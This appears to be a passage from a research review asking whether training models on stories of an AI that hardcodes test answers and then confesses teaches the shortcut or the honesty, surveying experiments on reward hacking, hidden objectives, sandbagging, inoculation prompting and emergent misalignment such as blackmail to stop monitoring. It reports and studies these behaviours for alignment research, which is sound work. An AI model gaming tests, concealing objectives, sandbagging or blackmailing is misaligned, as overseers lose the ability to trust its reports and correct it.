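Hu and colleagues got more reassuring results when they put their Haiku models through more realistic post-training, either on example conversations or with reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. This removed the increases in attempts to overwrite tests and in deception, except under one form of reinforcement learning, where deceptive reasoning remained at 1.5% against 0.1%. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained after every kind of post-training, though some may be noise. The benefit of the anti-hacking documents lasted through reinforcement learning but not through training on example conversations. A real developer would use both methods in sequence, which would probably remove more of the documents'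 effects.

But what a model has read can still influence it when its behavior shows little sign of it. Hu and colleagues also took models that showed very little reward-seeking reasoning after fine-tuning and trained them with reinforcement learning that gave reward hacks full marks. All of them hacked more, and those that had read the pro-hacking documents also reasoned about reward much more often than the others. Jose and Stastny similarly found that documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable sped up the learning of hacks. A confession story could therefore have no visible effect on the shortcut rate until the model is put in a coding environment with faulty tests.

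The authors compare this early work to results shared at a lab meeting. The documents also came in one block at the end of pretraining, which makes their contents unusually prominent. Later studies with larger models and more post-training have mostly found weaker effects.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is the most sobering of these studies. The researchers trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on about 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, either the good ones or the bad ones. They then gave each copy reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, with no safety training. The models still ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions, though with smaller gaps. In realistic conversations, the two sets of documents mostly led to similar behaviour, and both models did as well as or better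 than one trained on neither. On tests of agents at work, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

Those agent tests included coding problems that are impossible to solve honestly, so any model that passed them must have cheated. Wren's situation is almost exactly the same. The kind of AI the model had read about made no clear difference to the overall result. OpenAI's researchers suggest that bad examples might even help, because reading about misconduct of either sort could make it more salient, so that the model learns good behaviour faster in later training. They also raise the concern that the documents may have made models better at recognizing tests.

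#### When later training agrees with the documents

Kutasov and colleagues found, by contrast, that the benefit of documents about the constitution survived reinforcement learning, and that combining the documents with reinforcement learning worked better than using either alone. The simplest explanation for the different results is that their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also taught, while OpenAI's rewarded right answers in mathematics and code.

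Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, give good evidence that models copy the conduct of AIs they read about. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, or hire the cheapest crew. A model read 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then trained on 8,192 example assignments. In every example, the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples fit either motive. When the charter later required a more expensive crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the experimenters changed 164 of the examples (2%) so that the clerk hired the cheaper crew against the charter, that rate fell to 13%.

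Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' effect, even without contrary examples. In a different model, reading about the charter raised the rate of following it by 34% when the later training used examples, but only by 8% when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it often discussed the charter, sometimes word for word, and then chose the cheap crew anyway. The models whose behaviour had flipped also kept endorsing the charter in conversation. In a milder case, Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports that early versions of a trained Gemini model could list the traits in its documents but didn't reliably act on them. A model's answer about what Wren should have done is therefore poor evidence of whether it would write to Dana.

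The effects of training on documents can also fade when later training doesn't contradict them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on a few thousand documents linking AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, against 40% for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs with similar content. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. The effect might last longer with more documents, since this set was very small.

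Reinforcement learning on coding tasks may reward the hardcoding a model picks up from confession stories, but it usually ignores the disclosure. On this evidence, the hardcoding should survive or grow while the disclosure may gradually disappear, so a model could end up with a higher shortcut rate and its original disclosure rate. This inference combines several experiments, none of which measured disclosure. Turpin and colleagues' model is a partial counterexample, since its habit of admitting cues grew stronger during reinforcement learning that never rewarded it. But that model had learned the habit from worked answers to the same kind of question, which teach it more directly than fiction does.

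Later training can help as well. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents explaining the principles they should follow, then on simple conversations applying those principles. On tests similar to the blackmail scenario, harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, but no documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. In a toy version, two models read different explanations of the cheeses before training on identical statements about them. Depending on the explanation, one generalized toward affordable things and the other toward American ones. The Wren stories might likewise do little by themselves but change what the model takes from later examples of disclosure, or from later rewards for hardcoding.

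### From good or bad AIs to one that is both

The copying hypothesis and the character hypothesis make the same prediction for nearly all these experiments. The AI in the documents either always hacks or never does, or it picks either the good option or the bad one, so a model that behaves badly after reading about a bad AI may have copied its acts or adopted its character. Confession stories distinguish the two hypotheses because the character does something bad and then responds well to it. Hu and colleagues, Kutasov and colleagues, and Tice and colleagues all varied how good the AI was overall, but none of them paired a bad act with a good response to it. Their results make it likely that a model would become more like Wren, but they don't show whether it would learn Wren's shortcuts or Wren's honesty about them.

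*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* is a closer case, because its training documents pair a bad act with a comment on it. In a typical one, an AI tells a user with signs of a heart attack to rest and take ibuprofen. A researcher then explains in a note that the AI did this only because it was in a special mode for studying unsafe behaviour, and that it would normally send the user to emergency services. The model was trained on about 300 million tokens of these documents and then had ordinary chat training. Before any further training on bad advice, and with an ordinary prompt, it gave dangerous advice in 0% of tests and misbehaved in 2% of a broader set.

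That is probably the best evidence against simple copying. The model had read an enormous number of demonstrations of an AI doing harm and did almost none of it. But the documents tied the harm to a special mode that the ordinary prompt didn't mention. Wren's hardcoding isn't tied to a special mode. It happens with a difficult bug and a six o'clock release, the same conditions the model will work in. The comment also comes from a human observer, whereas in a confession story the AI itself has to respond well.

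The number of documents also mattered. The experimenters then trained the models to give dangerous advice in the special mode and measured how often they also gave it in ordinary use. The rate was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents, at 26% of answers, and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. One possible reason is that, with more documents, the examples of bad conduct become more prominent than the condition attached to them. If confession stories work the same way, a larger set could teach more of the shortcut without teaching more of the disclosure, so a developer who sees a weak effect shouldn't simply write more stories.

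Unlike Hu and colleagues' documents, confession stories also show the act. When Baines and colleagues replaced demonstrations of two charter rules with general descriptions of AIs following them, the documents had less effect on whether the model followed those rules. Showing Wren copy the eleven dates might therefore teach more per token than a general remark that AIs sometimes hardcode answers. Showing the message to Dana might likewise teach more about confessing than a general remark would. But Hu and colleagues' documents had other advantages, since they described reward hacking as something Claude always does and repeated this over far more text than most developers would devote to confessions. It's hard to say whether the near-doubling they found overstates or understates the effect confession stories would have.

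The model may also learn about Wren's behaviour without adopting it as its own. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model trained on documents about the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. Tice and colleagues wrote another set of stories about a virtuous being with an invented name, and saw some sign of better behaviour when they told the model that it was that being. A model could therefore learn a lot about how Wren acts but apply only some of it when acting as itself. There's no obvious reason it would copy the disclosure but not the shortcut.

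Finally, a model can learn a pattern too broadly even when every example of it is sensible. Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, using examples in which asking was reasonable. The model began asking for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". According to the researchers, a model that sees too many cases of "if X then Y" can reduce its loss by learning to always do Y. In a set of confession stories, X is being stuck on a task, and Y is Wren's whole routine. A model that learned Y too broadly might hardcode answers to problems it could have solved, or confess to shortcuts it never took.

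## What models learn from examples of admitted errors

Most experiments so far have shown models an AI that was good or bad throughout. The study that comes closest to measuring what a model learns from a wrong act paired with its admission used quiz questions rather than fiction.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the user asks a school-level factual question, the assistant answers, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. Half of the answers are planted errors, meaning deliberately wrong answers written into the training data so that it can also show the model admitting them. For example, when asked for the term for the death of cells due to injury or disease, the assistant says "apoptosis" instead of "necrosis", and then admits that this was false. The method, self-report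 fine-tuning, trains on both of the assistant's turns, so the model practises giving the wrong answers as well as admitting them. An unmasked confession story likewise trains the model on both Wren's shortcut and Wren's message.

### Admitting to secret instructions

Li and colleagues then tested the model on tasks unrelated to quizzes. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors. Its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, also included instructions to favour American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more, and to keep this secret. Afterwards, an interrogator asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

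Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a hidden objective. After fine-tuning on a few hundred quiz questions, it almost always admitted to having one when it did, and claimed one at most 1% of the time when it didn't. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives admitted with the share of admissions that are true, rose from 0 to 0.98 across four tasks. Further questioning drew out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before fine-tuning.

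The training increased disclosure without significantly changing how often GPT-4.1 carried out the hidden objectives. A writer of confession stories would want that result, but it is weak evidence about shortcuts. The model favoured the airline because its instructions told it to, so the test reveals little about what it would do without them. There were also only 20 runs per task in each condition. The model admitted to having the objective whether or not it had achieved it, so it was reporting its instructions more than its actions.

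Some of the candour may have been disobedience. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, GPT-4.1 followed the system prompt 72% of the time before training and 61% after. A model that gives its system prompt less weight will also follow fewer of the prompt's instructions to keep secrets. Li and colleagues traced the drop to the practice in giving false answers. They think the drop contributed to the admissions but was probably not the main cause.

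### The wrong answers come too

The fine-tuned model gave false answers to 39% of 400 new questions of the same kind. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li measured this side effect on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, using only those that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly. A model they trained on planted errors got 48% of them wrong, and one trained with the original recipe got 43% wrong. Both error rates were close to that of the training data, in which half of the answers were wrong.

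The follow-up gives the untrained model's error rate as both 9% and "essentially 0%", without explaining the difference. The 9% may come from asking the questions again, since a model can miss a question it once got right. The increase is very large either way, and it is very clear evidence for the copying hypothesis.

If we count a wrong answer as a shortcut, the shortcut rate rose from 9% to 48%, a factor of 5.3. By the break-even formula, a model that initially disclosed 20% of its shortcuts would then have to disclose 85% to keep the undisclosed rate from rising. At *k* = 0.3, even disclosing all of them would not be enough to break even. The training made the model more honest only in situations other than the quiz questions. When asked about a quiz answer it had supposedly given, the untrained GPT-4.1 correctly judged whether it was true 99% of the time, and the fine-tuned model did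 so 96% of the time.

There are reasons to expect a smaller effect from stories. The planted errors were the assistant's own lines, in a question-and-answer form much like the test's, and no further training followed. A confession story describes an agent called Wren, and a developer would follow it with much more training. The errors also didn't spread very far. On three hard tests of science, mathematics and expert knowledge, the fine-tuned model did as well as it had before fine-tuning once it was told to reason step by step. This is less reassuring for confession stories, because developers will use the model in the situation the stories describe, a coding task with failing tests.

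Diluting the data might help. When Li and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary instruction data, the model admitted to hidden objectives as readily as before and revealed more details. But they tested this mixture only on the hidden objectives, so they did not show whether dilution also reduces the wrong answers, which is what a story writer would most like to know.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

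In the follow-up, the planted errors were answers that GPT-4.1 would not have given on its own. One way to fix this is to use mistakes the model really makes. Chaurasia and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 each question in a large multiple-choice set ten times and kept the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. They made one version of the training data with wrong answers from these samples and another with wrong options the model had never chosen. The questions and the rest of the wording of the conversations were the same in both.

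The repair nearly eliminated the side effect, but it also removed most of the benefit. The model trained on its own mistakes got 11% of the SimpleQA questions wrong, against 48% for the model trained on planted errors. In one test, the experimenters attributed an answer to the model, told it to argue for that answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was true. The model trained on planted errors disowned wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than right ones. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the gap was 5 points, the same as without any such training. The difference between the two models was even larger on the tasks with hidden objectives. Chaurasia and colleagues call this a negative result and conclude that the original method is suitable for auditing but not for a model that people will use.

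If the harm and the benefit always occur together, as they did here, it is hard to justify training on confession stories. It therefore matters why the safer version failed, and the evidence did not support two natural explanations.

Chaurasia and colleagues' results give little support to two possible explanations for why honesty carried over less in the model trained on its own mistakes than in the other model. The first is that the model treats its own mistakes as true, so disowning them doesn't amount to admitting anything false. But training on mistakes it made only occasionally, in about 13% of samples, gave nearly the same weak result as training on mistakes it made in about 65%. The second is that the model learned only to disown its own answers. It did disown its own errors more readily than the other model (47% against 27%), but both models rejected wrong answers from elsewhere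 89% of the time.

The test of belief may have covered too narrow a range of probabilities. If a whole answer is treated as one token, its loss is about 0.4 at a probability of 0.65, about 2 at 0.13, and about 7 at 0.001, where the answer would almost never turn up in ten samples. The two kinds of real mistake could therefore be much closer to each other in loss than to the planted errors. The planted errors' higher loss may change the model more, for better and for worse. Chaurasia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of an answer's near-zero probability from that of its foreign source. They also used a single closed model and mostly a single random seed, so someone should repeat the whole comparison before anyone relies on it.

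An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that models learn to report what they themselves believe, and that this practice carries over to new situations. The experiment used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 gets wrong every time, usually with the same answer, so the model presumably believes its mistake. The honesty effect largely disappeared when the admissions in the training data matched the facts. Most of it returned when they matched the model's belief instead, with the model disowning the right answer and vouching for the wrong one.

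Wren's message fits this well because Wren knows the parser is broken. A story in which a reviewer has to explain to a confused agent that its code cheats would fit badly. So the stories most likely to teach candour are those in which the AI knowingly does wrong, which are also the stories a developer least wants the model to copy.

The reason for the admission mattered too. Li and colleagues repeated the training with a system prompt that told the model to acknowledge factual errors when asked. On two of the four tasks, the trained model then revealed no details of its hidden objective. A prompt describing an assistant who values honesty above everything else had the opposite effect on two tasks. The effect of the training also weakened when Li and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the admissions, so that the assistant sometimes stood by a false answer or disowned a true one. Even a modest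 number of mistaken confessions might therefore make a set of stories noticeably less useful.

Training a copy is one way to keep the benefit without the wrong answers, because the model doing the work never trains on a planted error. Li and colleagues had the fine-tuned model answer questions about work the original GPT-4.1 had done, as though it had done the work itself. The fine-tuned model scored 0.90 on the main question about hidden objectives, down from 0.98, and a prepared cover story now misled it on every task. The copy can report only on the transcripts it is given, and it can't make the model doing the work more candid.

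### Masking the planted error

Li and colleagues also masked the first answer, so that the model still read the false answers but was trained to produce only the admissions. Masking removed most of the benefit. The model admitted to hidden objectives far less often on two tasks and revealed no details on any task. When they kept the mask but added an instruction to answer falsely to the conversations that contained false answers, part of the benefit returned.

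That result may have a simple explanation, though it looks bad for masking Wren's first paragraph. Before this training, GPT-4.1 already admitted false quiz answers nearly every time someone asked, so the masked version had almost nothing to teach it. Training on the false answers without the admissions cut the model's accuracy about its own answers from 99% to 72%. Li and colleagues suggest that planted errors make the model less truthful on these questions, which leaves more for the admissions to correct. If so, the false answers helped only because they first made the model less truthful.

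By contrast, a model that has just hardcoded a function and hasn't been questioned probably stays silent fairly often, so masked stories could still make it speak up more. A developer can check this before writing any stories by starting the model just after a shortcut and counting how often it speaks up. The 72% figure also suggests that training on stories that end before the message to Dana could make a model less candid as well as more likely to cheat.

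Several methods for teaching models to recover from ordinary mistakes routinely mask the error. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, used a stronger model to monitor a small agent during simulated shopping, housework and science experiments. When the agent took a wrong step, the stronger model supplied a first-person reflection and a better action. The final training set included 708 of these records, with the wrong steps masked. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) and *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) do much the same for reasoning problems.

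Masking the error doesn't guarantee that the model learns to use the rest of the example. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes a pilot in which models with four and eight billion parameters trained on corrections that a checker had verified. The more corrections they trained on, the better they predicted corrections to questions they hadn't seen. But they didn't reliably get better at recovering from errors, and some lost accuracy more broadly. The pilot used only about a hundred questions per model. Even so, a falling loss on Wren's message isn't enough to conclude that the model has learned to send one like it.

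Training can also penalise the unwanted words rather than just masking them. Wang and colleagues tried this on their toxic Reddit comments, replacing the usual loss on a flagged token with −log(1 − p), which grows as the model assigns the token a higher probability p. The penalty kept toxic output low, as masking did, and the effects of both methods lasted through later ordinary instruction training. But the penalised model was worse than the masked one at predicting harmless Reddit comments. A penalty on Wren's first paragraph might similarly make a model worse at legitimate work that involves opening test files.

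### Errors corrected on the spot

An older result is much more encouraging. Ye and colleagues pretrained small models on computer-generated maths problems. At the start of each solution step, they inserted a false start with a fixed probability. Each false start named a quantity that couldn't be calculated yet, and was followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so those given more false starts trained on fewer problems.

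The models trained on false starts still did better. On problems longer than any in training, accuracy rose from 78% with error-free data to 94% when the probability of a false start was 50%. This gain did not require masking the errors.

The models also made far fewer errors than their training data contained. At an error probability of 20%, the data contained about one false start for every four steps, but the trained models made fewer than 0.3 per problem, even on long problems. At 50%, the data contained about one per step, and the models made between two and four on each long problem. Masking reduced that number. The models therefore copied some errors at the highest rate, but then corrected them.

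Ye and colleagues explain this by how often correct steps and errors appear. If one step in five begins with an error, the correct step is still the most likely continuation, so a model that favours likely continuations will nearly always write it. Even if half the steps begin with an error, the errors are spread across many different quantities, so a correct step can still be more likely than any particular error.

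They also tried a simpler kind of false start, which named a quantity from later in the same solution. Sometimes that quantity could already be computed, so the data included retractions of valid steps. When false starts were inserted with a probability of 10%, the models averaged about 95% accuracy over all the tests, compared with 92% for error-free data. At 50% they averaged only 75%, so needless retractions did harm when they were frequent.

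*RetrySQL* (2025) uses the same kind of data to train models that write database queries. *Shape of Thought* (2025) studies uncorrected errors. It fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model on worked maths solutions, replacing a growing share of them with thoroughly wrong ones. With a quarter of the solutions wrong, the model did about as well as one trained on correct solutions written by people, but 5 percentage points worse than one trained on a stronger model's solutions. Accuracy then fell steadily as the share rose to 100%. Some tolerance for bad examples seems common in mathematics.

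### Why the two results differ

The maths models mostly did not reproduce the errors in their data, while GPT-4.1 reproduced the errors planted in its data nearly half the time. The stage of training is the only difference between these experiments that anyone has varied on its own.

Ye and colleagues took a model that they had pretrained on error-free problems and fine-tuned it on the data with false starts. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. With the smallest set, accuracy on the longest of the medium-difficulty problems fell from 78% to 63%, or to 74% with the errors masked. When they instead updated the whole model, on as many tokens as it had seen in pretraining, accuracy rose to 88% and masking made almost no difference. So the same errors with the same corrections can help or hurt, depending on how the model is trained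 on them. Midtraining normally updates the whole model, as in the favourable case, but confession stories would be a tiny fraction of the training data, so the model would get far less training on them than this model got on false starts.

The timing of the correction probably matters too. In the maths data, each error is corrected at once, while in the quiz data the false answer stands until someone asks about it. Wren is somewhere in between. The message goes out promptly without anyone asking, but the fake function is still in the code when it arrives, so anyone who reads only the code sees the cheat without the correction.

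Hardcoding the dates also differs from a false start in being a choice rather than a slip. The counting argument works only because the slips in the maths data were random. If most stories in a set have an AI that hardcodes test answers when it gets stuck, the probability is concentrated on one act in one kind of situation, and the argument no longer applies. Varying the shortcuts might help, but it may not be enough. GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers in general even though the false quiz answers were all different.

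Confession stories look more like the quiz data than the maths data, both in timing and in the nature of the act. That's a reason to expect some increase in shortcuts, but the 48% figure is a poor guide to how large it would be.

### Rewarding reports of the model's own conduct

OpenAI's confession training does not require planted errors. The model writes a report on its own answer, in which it lists what the answer should have done, judges whether it did each of these things, and mentions any doubts. A second model grades the report without being told whether the answer really complied.

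Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that even when a model learns to fool the grader of its answers, honesty should usually be the easier way to earn reward from the grader of its confessions. Suppose that on a hard coding task an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the answer grader. The model will then learn to hack. But it can easily write an honest report of the hack, and the confession grader can easily check it because it says where to look. If a lie about the hack works half the time, honesty earns more reward as long as the confession grader accepts honest reports more than half the time.

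OpenAI trained a model using a grader that was bad at counting words. One request was for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence regardless of its real length, and the grader gave this credit more and more often. Although the same grader scored the model's confessions, they became more accurate, until the model was admitting nearly all of its failures. Hacking and disclosure rose together, as they might after training on confession stories. Here, though, the hacking came from the flawed reward for answers, and the reward for confessions gave no credit for the hack itself.

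OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. Its headline figure of 4.4% is the trained model's rate of undisclosed bad behaviour, *u*, and doesn't measure how much the training helped.

Barak and colleagues later compared reports from before and after a newer version of the training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, it became more likely to name the instruction it had broken and less likely to say it was unsure. On a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose, the reports seemed to get worse. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to stay under a score that would have stopped its deployment. These cases are hard to dismiss entirely, because an overseer would want to know that motive.

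It is less clear that the model became more honest. GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well before this training, and when it left something out of a report, the cause was nearly always confusion, with no sign that the omission was deliberate. The training may have made it more thorough instead. The masked quiz experiment somewhat supports this doubt, since there too a model that was already honest had little to learn from practicing honesty further.

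Barak and colleagues have evidence against the simplest sceptical explanation, that the model had only learned to please its grader. The tests differed from the training tasks, and a separate judge looked for the specific bad behaviour each test was meant to provoke. A model that searches harder for its own failures is also useful to an overseer, whether or not we call that honesty.

The most useful missing comparison is with a model that learns the word-count hack without confession training. OpenAI compared its main model with a control trained without confessions, but it didn't run such a control in the word-count experiment. Without the training, the model's confessions might have stayed about as accurate as they were at the start, which would mean the training caused the improvement. They might also have improved anyway, because a model that has learned to fake its word counts deliberately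 already has the information it needs to confess accurately.

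## Choosing how the story explains the shortcut

Wren's story hardly explains the hardcoding. The parser kept breaking, the release was close, and Wren copied the dates. An author could add a sentence just before that moment to account for it, and there are three obvious candidates:

- The shortcut was wrong: "Wren knew this was cheating and that Dana would never agree to it."
- The shortcut was permitted: "Dana had told the agents that gaming the tests was fine on this project, because it showed where the tests were weak."
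- The shortcut was out of character: "Wren had never faked a result before, but every honest attempt had failed and the release was twenty minutes away."

No published experiment compares these explanations in a story. The best evidence comes from inoculation prompting, where adding one sentence changes what a model learns from the same bad behaviour.

### How one sentence can change the lesson

Inoculation prompting suits training examples that teach something useful along with something unwanted. The developer asks only for the unwanted part in an instruction added during training, and later removes that instruction.

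In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on short maths problems with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Under a neutral prompt, the model picked up both habits. When every training example carried the instruction "You always respond in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in capitalised English 75% of the time, although none of the training answers were in English. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in uncapitalised Spanish 96% of the time. Without either instruction in training, the rates were 2% and 0%. The test prompt asked for concise answers, and without that request the 75% fell to 35%, so the size of the effect can depend on wording that seems irrelevant.

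The likely reason is that training pushes harder toward tokens to which the model gave a low probability. The push on the right token's raw score, from which the model computes probabilities, is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. For a Spanish word with a probability of 0.01, 1 − p is 0.99. If the instruction has already raised the word's probability to 0.9, 1 − p is only 0.1. The instruction doesn't make the capital letters any more probable, so training mostly changes how the model capitalizes.

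The instruction works only if it accounts for the behaviour and the model understands that it does. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code under different prompts. A prompt mentioning that the code often contains subtle errors protected the model from wider bad behaviour, while a very similar prompt that left out the errors did not. In another test, they taught a model that an assistant called Alice answers in German and one called Bob answers in Spanish, then trained it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice." Bob still answered in Spanish. When they skipped the first step and trained with the same prompt, Bob switched to German.

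So an explanation in Wren's story can only help if the model has already learned that such a reason makes the shortcut likely. A deadline probably qualifies, because pretraining text describes plenty of programmers who cut corners to meet one. An invented reason wouldn't explain the shortcut until the model had learned what the reason meant.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, tested the method on hardcoding. They trained a small model on Python problems in which every answer just returned the value that the one visible test checked for. For inoculation, they added instructions such as a request for code that passes the given test and fails on other inputs. They then tested the model without the instruction and counted an answer as correct if it also passed two hidden tests. With two of the four inoculation prompts,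 the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, presumably because it had still learned Python syntax and how to follow the format from the hacked examples. Four instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse.

Wichers and colleagues also sketch a formula for how much of a behaviour the model will pick up:

after − before = g × (target − prompted)

*Before* and *after* are how strongly the model shows the behaviour under an ordinary prompt, before and after training. *Target* is the level in the training data, *prompted* is the level the untrained model shows with the inoculation prompt, and *g* is the fraction of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose a model hardcodes 5% of its answers under an ordinary prompt, every answer in the training data is hardcoded, and *g* is 1. If the inoculation prompt alone gets the untrained model to hardcode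 80% of its answers, training adds 20 percentage points and the model ends at 25%. If the prompt has no effect, training adds 95 points and the model ends at 100%. In a small test with other traits, such as brevity and playfulness, *g* was usually close to 1.

The formula fits the hardcoding experiment, the one most like Wren's story, less well. None of the inoculation prompts got the untrained model to hardcode anything, so by the formula they should not have helped. Wichers and colleagues point out that this model had no earlier training in following instructions. Perhaps it learned what the prompt meant during the first few training steps. In three other settings, and with a different model on the coding problems, prompts that drew out more of the behaviour generally protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

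#### What this means for the wording of a story

Training on a story differs from inoculation prompting because the explanation is part of the text and nobody removes it afterwards. But the loss works the same way, which has a few consequences a writer can use. These are inferences, since nobody has tested them on fiction.

A model predicts text from left to right, so only words before the shortcut can make it less surprising. If Wren first mentions the deadline in the message to Dana, the explanation comes too late to weaken the push toward copying the dates. It could still change what the model concludes about AIs in general, but the evidence for that effect is much weaker.

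The explanation also has to account for the shortcut itself. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the assistant praised users and agreed with them, prompts asking for praise reduced the praise, but the model still agreed with wrong answers. Similarly, saying that Wren was tired might explain sloppy code but not a faked result.

A third consequence is that the story's opening line may reduce how much the model learns from the confession. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both empathetic and playful, and tried to inoculate it against the playfulness. The model learned less playfulness, but it also failed to learn the empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic anyway. An opening line such as "Wren always owned up to its mistakes" could have a similar effect, because it makes the message to Dana less surprising and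 so leaves the model less to learn from it. The quiz experiments with planted errors offer mixed support for this. An instruction to admit errors weakened the spread of honesty, but a description of a very honest assistant strengthened it.

### What permission does when the model earns rewards

Midtraining on stories comes before reinforcement learning, so the developer also needs to know how an explanation affects the model when training rewards hacking. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, studied models that learned to reward hack on coding tasks and then behaved badly in very different situations, such as by sabotaging safety research. This is called emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to broad bad behaviour. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, when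 a system prompt presented hacking as acceptable during training, the models still hacked but did not go on to misbehave more widely.

Jose and Stastny reproduced this with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. Their misalignment score averages ten measures. Eight are ratings of simulated conversations in which another model probes for bad conduct. The other two are scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, or frame a colleague for a legal violation. Models that learned to hack without permission scored clearly worse than models that never learned to. When the prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models still learned to hack but scored about the same as the models that never had.

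Permission therefore changed what else the models learned but did not stop them from hacking. Wichers and colleagues did reduce hardcoding with their prompts, but they removed the request before testing and used problems where hardcoding earned no reward. In reinforcement learning, the environment determines the hack rate by rewarding the hack. When nearly every task ends in a shortcut, *s* is close to 1 and the undisclosed rate is about 1 − *d*, so only more disclosure can lower it.

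One attempt to reproduce the benefit failed. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained a seven-billion-parameter model six times, each time with a different line about hacking in the prompt. The lines ranged from a request to hack to a statement that hacking is misaligned. The model learned to hack in all six runs, and it learned fastest when the prompt favoured hacking. On the blackmail and framing scenarios, the model was most misaligned under the prompts meant to inoculate it.

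This is weak evidence against inoculation. The study had one run per prompt, and its models mostly showed little misalignment after learning to hack, which left little for a prompt to prevent. Someone replying under the post by Golechha and colleagues agrees that low rates and wide error bars make the comparison hard to interpret. The result on hacking seems more solid because it fits the other studies. The model learned to hack once hacking was rewarded, even if told the hack was wrong, and it learned sooner if told the hack was acceptable.

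### Moving the explanation into documents

In all these experiments, the explanation is in the prompt while the model learns to hack. A developer who relies on confession stories hopes for a harder result, because the explanation appears only in midtraining and the prompts for later coding tasks never mention it.

Jose and Stastny tested this with their documents on acceptable reward hacking, which had made their model quicker to hack. The documents justify hacking as a way to help developers find and patch flaws in their training environments. Before reinforcement learning, the approach seemed to have worked. The model gave favorable answers about reward hacking, continued to do so when another party argued against it, and approved of its own hacked solutions more than the original model did.

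After reinforcement learning, the models trained on the documents were the most misaligned of all. Their four runs had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents, and they did worse on all ten measures. The documents alone made blackmail more common in the monitoring scenario before the models learned to hack, but misalignment rose much further once they did.

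Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because the model had already learned in pretraining to associate reward hacking with being a bad AI, and the documents had to break that association. To check that documents can affect later training at all, they wrote about 19,000 others that linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that an act is right if its results are good. The model had no strong existing association between the two. After training on these documents and then learning to hack, it gave consequentialist reasons for its ethical judgements much more often. Neither the documents nor the hacking had this effect alone.

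If that explanation is right, a story can probably teach "an AI that takes a shortcut tells someone" more easily than "an AI that takes a shortcut is still a good AI", because the first adds an idea while the second contradicts what the model has read many times. But a story about a candid cheat also goes against earlier training, since most cheats in pretraining text presumably hide what they did. The experiment also used only one model, one set of coding problems and far less text than a large developer could write.

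#### Bad conduct with a note attached

The documents in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* look more like confession stories, because they follow the AI's bad conduct with a researcher's note that blames it on a special mode. The mode's name is a marker that was new to the model. The experimenters put this marker in the system prompt while training the model to give dangerous advice, and left it out of the tests.

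Training on the documents reduced the share of dangerous answers to new questions of the same kind to 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model that had the same later training and prompts but had not been trained on the documents. On six tests of wider misconduct, the rate was 0.17 instead of 0.41.

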